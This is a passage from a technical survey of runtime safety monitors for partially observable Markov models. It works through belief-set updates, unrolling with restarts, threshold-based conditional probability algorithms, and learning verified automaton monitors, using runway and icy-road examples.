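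Junges and colleagues propose rounding probabilities up to limit the number of digits. This is safe if the monitor then divides by a number that is never higher than the true total, although its estimates will drift upwards. For example, if the monitor rounds 3/4 and 1/4 up to 0.8 and 0.3, dividing by their sum, 1.1, would lower the first to 0.73, below its true value.

### Safe and unsafe shortcuts

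Whether a shortcut is safe depends on whether it shrinks or enlarges the belief set. If $B^-$ is a smaller set inside the belief set and $B^+$ is a larger set around it, then

$$\max_{b \in B^-} \sum_s b(s)\,r(s) \;\le\; R_r(\tau) \;\le\; \max_{b \in B^+} \sum_s b(s)\,r(s)$$

These relations still hold after later readings, because if one set contains another, updating both with the same action rules preserves the containment. A monitor that only enlarges its set is cautious, as Skurka and colleagues define the term, provided the exact worst-case risk is high enough.

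Dropping vertices or tracking only a random sample of beliefs shrinks the set. The worst-case risk computed from the smaller set may be too low, so it cannot justify staying silent. It can still justify an alarm, because if one tracked belief has an expected risk above the threshold, the true worst-case risk is above it too. The monitor can then raise the alarm without checking any other belief.

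A monitor can avoid tracking every vertex of the set by enlarging it to a set with a simpler description. Scarbro and Mangal do this for interval error rates. With these intervals, the number of extreme beliefs can also grow exponentially with the length of the trace, because each one combines a corner of the previous set with a choice of the lowest or highest error rate in each state. Their shield therefore tracks a belief envelope, a set that has a fixed number of bounds and is guaranteed to contain all the beliefs.

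The choice of bounds determines how much precision is lost. In the model with 20 roads, the simplest envelope would store the range of each position's probability, which is 0 to 1/20 for all 40 positions. Suppose ten of the roads are dangerous, with a state risk of 1 at both positions, and the other ten are harmless. The true risk is exactly 0.5, whatever the driver does, because the vehicle is on a dangerous road with probability 1/2. But the ranges alone allow a belief that gives 1/20 to each of the 20 dangerous positions, so the monitor would report a risk of 1. Including the total probability of each road makes the envelope exact, but this adds 20 constraints, and the designer has to know in advance that those totals matter.

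## Computing the worst-case risk by unrolling the model

The second algorithm of Junges and colleagues computes the worst-case trace risk by storing the trace instead of any beliefs. After each observation, it combines the model and the whole trace into a new Markov decision process, then uses a model checker to compute the highest probability with which any scheduler can reach one particular state. Model checkers compute such probabilities routinely, so the difficult part is building a process for which this probability equals the risk.

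### Turning the trace into a reachability problem

The construction has four steps.

1. *Give each state a single reading.* The algorithm replaces each state $s$ with one copy $(s,z)$ for every reading $z$ that the sensor can output there. The sensor's probabilities move into the transitions:

$$P'((s,z),a)((s',z')) = P(s,a)(s')\cdot \mathrm{obs}(s')(z')$$

2. *Copy the model once per observation.* Each copy forms a layer, and every transition leads from one layer to the next. A state now records the time as well, and the layered model has no loops.
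3. *Turn the state risk into a probability.* Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest state risk. From a state $s$ in the last layer, the process moves to a new state called *goal* with probability $r(s)/r_{\max}$, and otherwise to a new state called *stop*. The monitor multiplies the final answer by $r_{\max}$.
4. *Restart every path that contradicts the trace.* When a path enters a state whose reading differs from the one the monitor received at that time, the process returns to its initial state.

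For the vehicle beside the runway, the first step gives four states, because Clear and Runway can each occur with either reading. If the driver goes from Clear, the probability of reaching Runway with a "runway" reading is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the probability of staying in Clear with a "runway" reading is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The remaining probability of 1/2 is for "clear" readings, and it is sent back to the start if the monitor received "runway".

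The state risk is again 1 in Runway and 0 in Clear, so every path that fits the trace and ends in Runway reaches the goal. The table shows what happens in one attempt to produce two "runway" readings.

| Driver's two choices | Fits the trace, ends in Runway | Fits the trace, ends in Clear | Returns to the start | Probability of eventually reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait, wait | 0 | 8/128 | 120/128 | 0 |
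| wait, go | 12/128 | 4/128 | 112/128 | 3/4 |
| go, wait | 27/128 | 7/128 | 94/128 | 27/34 |
| go, go | 33/128 | 5/128 | 90/128 | 33/38 |

Let $x$ be the probability that the process eventually reaches the goal if the driver always goes. An attempt reaches it directly with probability 33/128. With probability 90/128 the process starts again, and its chance is once more $x$:

$$x = \frac{33}{128} + \frac{90}{128}\,x$$

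The solution is 33/38, which is the upper end of the belief interval and the worst-case trace risk. The last column contains the same four values that the belief update produced, and the model checker returns the largest.

### Why the restart gives the right answer

The restart works like *rejection sampling*, which estimates conditional probabilities by simulation. To estimate where the vehicle is after two "runway" readings, one could simulate the system repeatedly, discard every run with different readings, and look at the first run that matches. Discarding the other runs does not change the proportion of matching runs that end on the runway.

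For a fixed scheduler, let $W$ be the probability that one attempt produces the trace, and $G$ the probability that it produces the trace and then reaches the goal. The process makes a further attempt only if all earlier ones contradicted the trace, so its total probability of reaching the goal is

$$G + (1-W)\,G + (1-W)^2\,G + \cdots = \frac{G}{W}$$

This ratio is the probability of the goal given the trace. Multiplying it by $r_{\max}$ gives the expected state risk under the belief that this scheduler produces.

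A scheduler in the restart model could also change its behaviour between attempts, which no driver can do in a single landing, but this does not raise the maximum. If the attempts use different schedulers, the overall probability of the goal is at most a weighted average of their ratios $G/W$, which cannot exceed the largest ratio. A scheduler that can never produce the trace restarts forever and reaches the goal with probability zero, so it cannot raise the maximum either. *Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2014) proves in general that the highest conditional probability in the original model equals the highest ordinary probability in the restart model.

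Maximising $G$ and $W$ separately and dividing the results can give a dangerously low risk. After two "clear" readings, $G$ is highest, at 12/128, for a driver who waits and then goes, while $W$ is highest, at 72/128, for a driver who waits twice. The quotient is 1/6, but the true worst-case risk is 3/10, for a driver who goes twice. An earlier algorithm avoided this error by computing the ratio for each scheduler in turn, which takes exponential time. Baier and colleagues report that the problem was suspected to be computationally hard before they found their polynomial-time method.

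Their method also covers models in which the system may reach the goal before it meets the condition, or may loop forever with the condition still undecided. It handles the loops by letting the scheduler choose to restart. A monitor doesn't need to handle either case, because every attempt has at most as many steps as the trace and the risk counts only from the end of the trace. In the 2014 tests, a wireless-network model with about five million states took 165 seconds, compared with 31 seconds for the two unconditional probabilities together. That is acceptable for analysis before deployment, but a landing monitor needs smaller models or faster algorithms.

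### The complexity of the monitoring problem

The layered model grows linearly with the length of the trace, and model checking it takes time polynomial in its size. A monitor can therefore decide in polynomial time whether the worst-case trace risk exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Junges and colleagues prove that this problem is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Computer scientists generally believe that parallel processors cannot dramatically speed up such problems in the worst case.

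The question is easier when the threshold is zero. The risk is positive exactly when some path fits the trace and ends in a state with positive risk, whatever the probabilities along the way. Junges and colleagues place this version in NLOGSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve by guessing while using very little memory. The computer would guess the path one state at a time, remembering only the current state and the position in the trace.

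To find the maximum risk, the model checker only has to consider schedulers that choose one action for each time and state. Other schedulers never raise the maximum, because some vertex attains it and these schedulers generate all the vertices. There are exponentially many of them, but the model checker can avoid listing them by comparing the actions in each state using the values of the states that follow.

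### The same problem as a system of flows

The polynomial bound seems to contradict the exponential growth of the belief set. A derivation from the definitions shows why it does not. Let $y_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the readings up to time $t$ match the trace, the system is in state $s$ at time $t$, and the scheduler chooses action $a$ there. For a trace $z_0 \ldots z_n$, these numbers satisfy

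$$\sum_a y_0(s,a) = \iota(s)\cdot \mathrm{obs}(s)(z_0)$$

$$\sum_a y_t(s',a) = \mathrm{obs}(s')(z_t) \sum_{s,a} P(s,a)(s')\, y_{t-1}(s,a) \qquad (0 < t < n)$$

$$m(s') = \mathrm{obs}(s')(z_n) \sum_{s,a} P(s,a)(s')\, y_{n-1}(s,a)$$

The variables behave like flows through the layers. The probability leaving a state equals the probability entering it, minus the part that the sensor factor removes because it contradicts the trace. The numbers $m(s')$ are the final masses, which the monitor would normalise to obtain a belief.

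Every scheduler gives nonnegative numbers that satisfy the equations. Conversely, any nonnegative solution describes a scheduler, which chooses $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ with probability

$$\rho_t(s)(a) = \frac{y_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} y_t(s,a')}$$

and makes an arbitrary choice where the denominator is zero. The solutions therefore form a polytope that represents all schedulers at once, and the belief set consists of their normalised final masses.

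For two "runway" readings, the driver who always goes sends a flow of 1 through "go" at the start. Of this, 1/8 reaches Clear and 3/8 reaches Runway, each with a "runway" reading. After the second step, the masses are 5/128 for Clear and 33/128 for Runway, as in the table.

The monitor wants the largest value of $\sum_s r(s)\,m(s)$ divided by the total mass $W = \sum_s m(s)$. A division makes the objective nonlinear, but a change of scale removes it. If the monitor divides every variable by $W$, the final masses add up to 1. The right-hand side of the initial equation then carries an additional factor $\kappa = 1/W$, which the monitor treats as one more unknown. What remains is a linear program:

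$$\text{maximise } \sum_s r(s)\,m(s) \quad \text{subject to the scaled flow equations and } \sum_s m(s) = 1$$

with all variables nonnegative. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time. The unknown $\kappa$ also has a meaning in the restart model, where it is the average number of attempts before the trace appears. For the driver who always goes, it is 128/38, or about 3.4.

In the model with 20 side roads, three readings of A lead to a belief set with 1,048,576 vertices. The linear program for the same trace has 81 flow variables, 40 final masses, the unknown $\kappa$ and 82 equations, and each further reading adds 80 variables and 40 equations. The belief set becomes complicated because the monitor discards the flows and keeps only the final masses, which makes the set a normalised projection of the flow polytope. A polytope with few constraints can have a projection with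 exponentially many vertices. A solver finds an optimal point in the flow polytope without computing the projection.

The proof that a monitor cannot safely drop vertices applies when the monitor chooses which ones to drop before the later readings arrive. An unrolling monitor computes nothing until it has all the readings, so it can use them to choose the worst action on each road.

### Measurements from 2021

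Junges and colleagues compared unrolling with forward filtering on 50 traces per benchmark, with up to 500 observations per trace and a limit of one second for each answer. On AIRPORT-B, a version of the landing problem, forward filtering finished none of the 50 traces, while unrolling finished all of them at a length of 100. On REFUEL, which models a robot that must recharge before its battery runs out, forward filtering did well, and longer traces did not slow it down.

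Much of this difference comes from the size of the support. When the support is small, the belief set usually has few vertices, and an update takes about as much computation after 500 observations as after five. The size of the support matters less for unrolling. More possible states make each layer wider, but the work grows with the number of transitions between layers rather than the number of action rules.

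The running time of unrolling depends more on the length of the trace. Each observation adds a layer to the unrolled model, and a monitor that answers after every observation has to analyse all the layers again each time. If the time for one answer is proportional to the number of observations so far, the total time grows with the square of the trace's length, so a trace of 500 observations takes about 100 times as long as one of 50.

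A monitor can sometimes discard old observations without changing the computed risk. If a reading leaves only one possible state, every scheduler leads to the same belief, and the monitor can discard the earlier observations. If the belief set has only a few vertices, the monitor can store them and start a new unrolled model with an initial choice between them. Otherwise, it can still discard old observations by allowing any starting belief over the states that were possible at the point where the new trace begins. This enlarges the belief set, so the reported risk may be too high but never too low. In the runway example, a monitor that kept only the second "runway" reading would have to allow for a vehicle that was already on the runway, and would report 0.90 instead of 0.87.

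The choice of solver also matters, because the restart adds a loop to a model that had none. *Value iteration*, a common approximate method, sets every state's value to zero and repeatedly replaces it with the best average of the next states' values. In a layered model without restarts, one pass from the last layer to the first gives the answer. With restarts, the initial state's value depends on itself. For two "runway" readings, each further attempt multiplies the remaining error by 90/128, so about 40 attempts bring the estimate within one millionth of the true value.

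Longer traces make this much worse. A driver who always goes produces 100 "runway" readings in a row with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²². A solver that stops when the values change by less than one millionth could stop while its estimate for the initial state is still practically zero, although the correct worst-case risk is about 0.89. For a safety monitor, this kind of error is worse than a missing answer, because a reported risk of zero makes the system look safe.

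Exact solvers avoid the error by calculating with fractions. One such method is *policy iteration*, which solves the equations for one scheduler, improves that scheduler's choices, and repeats until no improvement is possible. Junges and colleagues tested both exact and approximate solvers, and *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations* (Badings, Volk and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods based on policy iteration gave better results in experiments on unrolled models. But the fractions grow with the trace, and solving large systems of equations exactly is slow.

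### Removing the restart

A method from May 2026 avoids the loop altogether. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, begin with the question of whether the risk exceeds a threshold, which is all that an alarm requires. With state risks scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a scheduler's risk exceeds $\lambda$ when $G/W > \lambda$. Multiplying by $W$ turns this condition into

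$$G - \lambda W > 0$$

The left-hand side is an expected reward. A path that fits the trace earns $1-\lambda$ if it reaches the goal and $-\lambda$ if it ends in *stop*. A path that contradicts the trace ends with no reward. The solver maximises the expected reward and checks its sign. On a model without loops, this takes one backward pass, in time linear in the size of the model.

For the two "runway" readings and a threshold of 0.8, the final value is 0.2 for Runway and −0.8 for Clear. The backward pass weights each value by the probability of moving to that state and receiving the observed reading.

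| State | Value if the driver waits | Value if the driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, before the second step | −0.2 | −0.025 |
| Runway, before the second step | 0.0625 (no choice) | 0.0625 (no choice) |
| Clear, at the start | −0.0063 | 0.0203 |

Before the second step, going is the better choice from Clear, so the solver carries −0.025 back to the start. The best value at the start is positive, so the worst-case risk exceeds 0.8 and the monitor raises the alarm. The same calculation with a threshold of 0.9 gives −0.0094, so the risk is below 0.9.

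Češka and colleagues find the risk itself by repeating the test and halving the range of possible values each time. A precision of one in a million takes at most twenty tests. They can often stop sooner, because a scheduler that is best at both ends of the range is also best everywhere in between. In the example, the driver who always goes is best at both 0.8 and 0.9, so the solver can calculate that driver's risk directly and obtain 33/38.

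Schedulers that cannot produce the trace have $G = W = 0$ and so earn zero. This does not affect an alarm, which requires a positive value, but it could cause an error in the search for the exact risk when every other scheduler earns less than zero. Češka and colleagues change the model beforehand so that every remaining scheduler produces the observations with positive probability.

The tests covered 318 problems from runtime monitoring, Bayesian networks and standard model-checking collections. With ordinary floating-point numbers, the restart method gave results with a relative error above 0.1% on 171 of them. The best version of the new method was always correct. A form of value iteration designed to guarantee its precision timed out on the problems where plain value iteration was wrong. The monitoring problems were chosen for their difficulty, so the proportion of wrong results does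 not estimate how often a typical monitor would fail.

A separate experiment reused the 2021 models, with ten traces of 250 steps each. The table gives the average time per trace in seconds, with the time for the slowest trace in brackets.

| Benchmark | 2021 implementation | Restart method built into Storm | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRPORT-B | 21.7 (23.9) | 6.71 (12.2) | 0.42 (0.54) |
| EVADE-I | 1.37 (2.67) | 0.35 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.12) |
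| EVADE-V | 17.6 (54.1) | 6.62 (24.8) | 0.86 (1.71) |
| REFUEL-A | 3.38 (6.13) | 1.00 (1.39) | 0.29 (0.38) |

Part of the gain comes from better preparation of the model inside Storm, which already made the restart method about three times as fast on AIRPORT-B. Removing the restart then sped it up by another factor of 16. For a deployed monitor, the time on the slowest trace matters more, and on EVADE-V, where two robots share a grid and must not collide, that trace still took longer than a second. The times also exclude loading the model and were measured on a workstation processor that an aircraft or a small robot might not carry.

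Version 1.13.0 of Storm includes the new algorithms. *noDice* (2026), which analyses probabilistic programs with open choices, describes the restart and Storm's repeated threshold test as the two general methods for conditional probabilities in Markov decision processes. It calls the threshold test highly suitable for this analysis because the rewards are quick to calculate in models without loops. Češka and colleagues have not yet extended their method to interval models. Skurka and colleagues developed a separate monitoring algorithm for those models, described in a later section.

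The methods in this section work for any risk that depends only on the state at the end of the trace, including an expected time from then on. Quantities that accumulate during the trace, such as the fuel burned so far, are harder. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) shows that the restart fails for them, using a process that succeeds or fails with probability 1/2 each. If every attempt burns one unit of fuel, a successful run burns one unit, but the restart model also counts the fuel burned in discarded attempts, so its expected total is two. According to Češka and colleagues, deciding whether such a conditional expectation exceeds a threshold is PSPACE-complete even without loops, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely.

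### Observations at uncertain times

All the methods so far assume that the monitor knows how many steps passed between readings. Badings and colleagues drop this assumption for systems that change state at random moments in continuous time. In their example, someone inspects a machine in the first week of every month but doesn't record the day. The order of the inspections is therefore known, but the time of each is known only to within a week. The method looks for the combination of possible inspection times that gives the highest risk, given what the inspectors observed.

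Stoller and colleagues handled gaps of unknown length by assigning a probability to each length, whereas Badings and colleagues treat the timing of observations as a nondeterministic choice. They unroll the model so that each state records the time and each action selects the time of the next observation. The transition probabilities depend on the time between observations. States that contradict an observation lead back to the start, as in the method of Junges and colleagues.

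Unlike the driver's choices, a scheduler's choice of inspection time must be the same in every hidden state, because an inspection happens at one particular time whatever state the machine is in. Suppose the vehicle beside the runway has a driver who goes half the time, the probability of Runway is 3/4, and either one or two steps then pass without a reading. The probability falls to 5/8 after one step and to 9/16 after two, so the worst case is 5/8, or 0.625. A scheduler that could see the vehicle would choose one step if it was on the runway and two if it was Clear, which gives 21/32, or about 0.656, a value that no single gap length produces.

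Badings and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that considers only schedulers that satisfy this restriction. They therefore calculate an upper bound by allowing all schedulers, which can only overestimate the risk. For a lower bound, they take a scheduler that chooses different times in different states and change its choices until the times match.

A continuous range of times also makes the unrolled model infinite. The method divides each range into a finite number of pieces and treats all the times in a piece as a single time. The transition probabilities vary within a piece, so the finite model gives each one a lower and an upper limit. If the resulting bounds on the risk are too far apart, the method splits the pieces that the worst-case scheduler uses and recalculates the bounds.

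In tests on five models with between 3 and 576 states, the bounds became reasonably tight within a minute. On a 74-state model of a system that can fail, the failure probability was between 0.071 and 0.072 for one sequence of four observations and between 0.965 and 0.970 for another. The bounds were wider on a model of two queues, at 0.130 and 0.163. The program checked its ten-minute limit only after each round of refinement, so the full runs lasted between about 11 and 49 minutes. The largest model took the longest and completed only two rounds. Badings and colleagues describe running the method in real time as a challenge for future work.

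## Checking a monitor before deployment

The monitors described so far store the model and calculate with it after every reading. This takes time and memory that a small onboard computer may lack, and engineers have to trust the calculation. *Monitoring with verified guarantees* (2023) points out that if a monitor starts emergency protocols, as a recent aviation standard proposes, the safety of the whole system depends on the monitor being correct.

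One response is to prove the inference algorithm correct. *Hidden Markov Models* (Wimmer, 2025) contains a computer-checked proof for the forward algorithm. Engineers would still have to show that the program on the aircraft implements the algorithm, rounds its numbers safely and always finishes in time.

Van der Maas and Junges instead do the inference at design time and deploy only a *finite automaton*. It has a fixed set of states, some of which have the alarm on, and a table that gives the next state for each state and reading. Each new reading takes one table lookup and no arithmetic, and the memory does not grow with the trace. Bollig also uses offline analysis to build online monitors, but they give logical verdicts instead of using a risk threshold.

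The table can be much larger than the model. For one version of EVADE, the benchmark with two robots on a grid, the automaton has 288 states and the sensor has 325 readings, so the table has 93,600 entries, while the model has 1,473 transitions. At two bytes per entry, the table would still fit into 200 kilobytes, but its main advantages are a predictable response time and a monitor simple enough to check exhaustively.

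### The icy-road example

Van der Maas and Junges illustrate the method with a car that can be on a dry road, on an icy road or off the road. The sensor detects a dry road but outputs "icy" in both other states. The model has no open choices, so it is a hidden Markov model.

| State now | Next state Dry | Next state Icy | Next state Off road | Reading in the state now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 9/10 | 1/10 | "dry" |
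| Icy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | "icy" |
| Off road | 0 | 0 | 1 | "icy" |

The car starts on a dry road, so the first reading is "dry". The state risk is 1 off the road and 0 elsewhere. After the readings "dry" and then "icy", the risk is 1/10. If the next reading is also "icy", the car may have stayed on the ice, with mass 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40, just left the road, with mass 9/40, or left it one step earlier, with mass 1/10 = 4/40. The two off-road cases have a total mass of 13/40, and all three cases have a total of 22/40, so the risk is 13/22.

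Now take an automaton that counts consecutive "icy" readings and turns the alarm on at two. It needs three states, for a count of zero, one, and two or more. Only four traces of up to three readings are possible:

| Trace | Risk | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| "dry" | 0 | off |
| "dry", "icy" | 1/10 | off |
| "dry", "icy", "dry" | 0 | off |
| "dry", "icy", "icy" | 13/22 | on |

With a threshold of 1/4, every response is correct. In this model the automaton is also correct on longer traces, because a "dry" reading identifies the state exactly and each further "icy" reading raises the risk. After a third "icy" in a row, the risk is 61/70. The automaton is in the same state for risks of 13/22 and 61/70, because the difference never affects an alarm.

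### Missed alarms, false alarms and correctness

Van der Maas and Junges define errors using two thresholds, a lower one $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ and an upper one $\lambda_{\text{high}}$, which may be equal. For a trace $\tau$ with risk $R(\tau)$:

- a *missed alarm* is a trace with $R(\tau) > \lambda_{\text{high}}$ on which the alarm is off;
- a *false alarm* is a trace with $R(\tau) < \lambda_{\text{low}}$ on which the alarm is on.

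A monitor is *correct* up to a horizon $h$ if it has no missed alarms and no false alarms among the possible traces of at most $h$ readings. Between the thresholds lies an inconclusive zone, where either response is acceptable. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.35, for instance, a correct monitor may or may not raise the alarm at a risk of 0.2. (The paper's symbols for the two thresholds change places between its definitions and its experiments, but the higher value always governs missed alarms.)

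These errors concern the risk rather than the outcome, so the alarm after "dry", "icy", "icy" is correct even though the car is still on the road in 9 of 22 such cases.

Other work uses "false alarm" differently. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) limits the probability that a monitor ever raises a false alarm during a run, where an alarm means that the observations no longer fit the model. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) looks for violations of a mathematical safety certificate. That paper also guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate but evaluates the monitor's accuracy only by experiment. Van der Maas and Junges allow no errors on any trace outside the inconclusive zone, however rare it is.

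A correct automaton always exists, because only finitely many traces have at most $h$ readings and an automaton could list the dangerous ones. Such a list would usually be far too long, so the practical problem is to find a compact automaton and prove that it is correct.

### Searching for a misclassified trace

Testing every trace is rarely possible. With 72 different readings, there can be more than 10¹⁸ traces of length ten. Van der Maas and Junges turn the search for a missed alarm into a search for a policy:

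1. *Combine the model with the automaton.* Each new state is a pair of a system state and an automaton state, so it also determines whether the alarm is on.
2. *Unroll the pairs up to the horizon.* As in the analysis of a single trace, the state risk becomes the probability of reaching a goal. Paths that end with the alarm on cannot be missed alarms, so they return to the start.
3. *Turn the next reading into a choice.* At each step the policy selects a reading, and every path that produces a different reading returns to the start.
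4. *Look for a suitable policy.* It must select the same reading in all states at the same time step, and it must reach the goal with a probability above the upper threshold.

Such a policy corresponds to exactly one trace, and the policy's probability of reaching the goal is the risk of that trace. Suppose an automaton for the icy road waits for three "icy" readings before raising the alarm. For traces of length three, the policy can select "icy" twice. One attempt then ends off the road with probability 13/40, on the ice with probability 9/40, and back at the start with probability 18/40. The process eventually reaches the goal with probability 13/22, above 1/4, so the search has found a missed alarm.

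The same reading must be selected in all states, or the check can overestimate the risk. Suppose engineers want to know whether any trace of four readings has a risk above 0.9. The true maximum is 61/70, or about 0.87. For the third reading, a policy with access to the car's state would select "icy" if the car was off the road and "dry" if it was on the ice. For the fourth, it would select "icy" if the car was off the road and "dry" if it was now on a dry road. In this model a dry stretch never follows another dry stretch, so every car still on the road would return to the start. Only the cars off the road would remain, which would give an apparent risk of 1 that no actual trace has.

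Badings and colleagues faced the same restriction with uncertain inspection times and dropped it to obtain an upper bound. Van der Maas and Junges keep the restriction, so their answer is exact. They use PAYNT, a program that searches for policies under such constraints and can often reject many candidates at once.

The policy first chooses a trace length, so that the check also covers shorter traces. To find false alarms, the construction keeps the paths that end with the alarm on, and the search looks for a trace whose probability of ending safely is above $1-\lambda_{\text{low}}$. Minimising the probability of danger instead would not work, because a policy could select readings that never occur and restart forever without reaching the goal.

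### Why the check is hard

Computing the risk of a single trace takes polynomial time, and Skurka and colleagues show that this remains true when the model's probabilities are known only as intervals. But Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking a monitor on all traces is coNP-complete if the horizon is written in unary. A misclassified trace proves that a monitor is incorrect and can be verified in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a trace exists unless P = NP.

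The proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause of a logical formula true. For a formula with $m$ clauses, van der Maas and Junges build a hidden Markov model as follows:

1. The model picks one of the clauses at random. The readings do not reveal which.
2. It then outputs "true" or "false" at random for each variable in turn, while its hidden state records whether any value so far satisfies the chosen clause.
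3. At the end it enters a dangerous state if the clause is satisfied and a safe state otherwise.

Each trace is an assignment. The outputs are equally likely whichever clause the model picked, so all clauses remain equally probable after any trace. The risk of a trace is therefore the fraction of clauses that its assignment satisfies.

The trace "true", "true" satisfies all three of the clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b", so its risk is 1. The other three traces satisfy two clauses each and have a risk of 2/3. Adding the clause "not a or not b" makes the formula unsatisfiable, and every trace then has a risk of 3/4. With a threshold just below 1, a monitor that never raises an alarm has a missed alarm exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments to consider.

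Van der Maas and Junges use the same construction to prove that even approximating the highest risk of any trace is APX-hard, so polynomial-time algorithms cannot get arbitrarily close to the maximum unless P = NP. The highest risk in the constructed model equals the largest fraction of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, for formulas with three variables per clause, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 90% of that maximum unless P = NP.

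The difficulty comes from having to find one trace that works for all the hidden states together. Finding the worst driver for a given trace is easy because the driver's choices can depend on the hidden state. If the readings could too, the model could output values that suit whichever clause it had picked, and the risk would be 1 even for the unsatisfiable formula.

### Learning an automaton with the help of the check

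So far the automaton was given. To construct one, van der Maas and Junges use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton from the answers to two types of query:

- A *membership query* is whether the alarm should be on after a particular trace. Ordinary inference on the hidden Markov model gives the answer.
- An *equivalence query* is whether a proposed automaton is correct. The exhaustive check either confirms that it is or returns a misclassified trace.

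L* assigns two traces to different states when it finds a continuation after which they need different responses. On the icy road, the traces "dry" and "dry", "icy" both require no alarm. But after one more "icy", their risks are 1/10 and 13/22, so they need different states. Once an automaton fits all the answers so far, L* submits it for checking. If the check returns a misclassified trace, L* uses that trace to refine the automaton and tries again.

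Early proposals tend to contain many errors, and testing a few random traces often finds them faster than the exhaustive check does. The program therefore tests up to 200 sampled traces first and runs the exhaustive check only if none of them reveals an error.

Membership queries need a definite answer even in the inconclusive zone, so the designers choose a third threshold between the other two. Van der Maas and Junges prove that the learned monitor is then correct.

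Van der Maas and Junges also define the answer to be "no alarm" for traces that are longer than the horizon or impossible in the model. Correctness covers neither case, but both matter in use. A learned automaton may switch its alarm off after the horizon even if the danger persists, so the horizon should cover the whole operation. An inference-based monitor would detect an impossible trace, which reveals an error in the model, but the automaton may continue without an alarm. Van der Maas and Junges describe the answer for impossible traces as an arbitrary design decision, so a cautious designer could choose an alarm instead.

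### How well the method works

Van der Maas and Junges tested their program, ToVer, on hidden Markov models based on the 2021 benchmarks, on larger versions of the icy road, and on the board game Snakes and Ladders. The table gives the time to confirm that some of the learned monitors were correct, with both thresholds at 0.3.

| Benchmark | Model states | Automaton states | Horizon | No missed alarms | No false alarms |
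|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | 132 | 31 | 10 | 6 s | 6 s |
| EVADE | 385 | 288 | 9 | 80 s | 79 s |
| AIRPORT | 128 | 394 | 10 | 1,257 s | 470 s |
| Snakes and Ladders | 101 | 489 | 16 | 1,439 s | 4,854 s |
| Icy road | 3 | 2 | 25 | under 1 s | 1,246 s |

The time needed to check a monitor can depend more on the horizon than on the size of the model. For the three-state icy road model, confirming that there were no false alarms took less than a second with a horizon of 10 but about 21 minutes with a horizon of 25. A landing monitor that receives several readings per second would go past a horizon of 25 within seconds.

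Van der Maas and Junges report that the REFUEL monitor is correct on 10²² traces. This cannot be the number of distinct traces, because 72 possible readings give fewer than 4 × 10¹⁸ traces of up to ten readings. The figure may be the number of candidates in the search. The guarantee does not depend on it, because the check covers every possible trace up to the horizon.

For comparison, they also ran L* with sampled tests alone, using up to 100,000 traces for each equivalence query. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the resulting monitor missed alarms, and in all six it raised no alarm on some trace with a risk of 1.00. Sampling finds common errors but can miss a very dangerous trace that is also very rare. In a separate test on two airport models, raising the number of samples from 10,000 to 100,000 did not reduce the number of missed alarms.

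Neither method was consistently faster. On a REFUEL model with 87 states, learning took 14 seconds with the exhaustive check and 128 seconds with sampling. On the 128-state airport model, the exhaustive check took about four and a half hours and sampling took 44 minutes, but the exhaustive check produced a smaller automaton, with 394 states instead of 655. Widening the inconclusive zone to 0.1–0.35 reduced this smaller automaton to 156 states and the learning time to less than two hours. On Snakes and Ladders, the wider zone sometimes made almost no difference, as when the two zones produced automata with 321 and 324 states.

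The experiments had limits of 24 hours and 15 GiB of memory. An airport model with 235 states exceeded these limits when the two thresholds were equal, but with the wider zone ToVer learned a correct monitor with 554 states in about five hours. The largest model, with 470 states, took ten and a half hours with the wider zone. Neither ToVer nor sampling finished on the icy-road models with 27 and 52 states and a horizon of 25. All these models are small compared with the 2021 airport benchmark, which had 20,910 states. However, all this work happens before deployment, when hours of computing may be acceptable.

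### What nondeterminism would add

The method covers only hidden Markov models. To use it for the vehicle beside the runway, a designer would have to assume a particular driver, and the proof of correctness would hold only for that driver.

For a Markov decision process, the check would have to use the worst-case trace risk. Confirming that a given trace is misclassified would still take polynomial time, by unrolling, so the problem would remain in coNP, but the search for such a trace would change. To find a missed alarm, the search would have to choose readings that are the same in all hidden states and driver's actions that may differ between them. Both would be chosen to raise the risk, so a single policy could still represent them. A false alarm is a trace on which the risk stays below the lower threshold for *every* driver. To find one, the search would have to choose readings that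 keep the risk low even for the driver who raises it most, so finding one good policy would no longer be enough.

In *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, Junges, Seshia and Torfah (2024) learned decision-tree monitors from Markov decision processes, and the monitors were accurate on benchmarks from autonomous systems. Their learning method answers equivalence queries by testing sampled traces. According to van der Maas and Junges, this gives much weaker guarantees than an exhaustive check.

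## Monitoring when the model's probabilities are uncertain

The monitors described so far rely on exact transition probabilities. Engineers usually have to estimate them from recordings or simulations, and limited data leave an error in every estimate. The observed trace is then consistent with a set of beliefs, even if the model has no nondeterministic choices.

Take the vehicle beside the runway again, but suppose that it moves purely at random. A Clear vehicle enters the runway in one step with probability $q$, and the engineers know only that $q$ lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Each value of $q$ gives a different hidden Markov model and a different belief. After two "runway" readings, the probability of Runway is

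$$\frac{39q-12q^2}{4+34q-8q^2}$$

This is 0.75 for $q = 1/4$, but it ranges from 0.70 to 0.79 over the whole interval. The range would be the same if a driver could choose any probability of going between 0.4 and 0.6, because going succeeds half the time.

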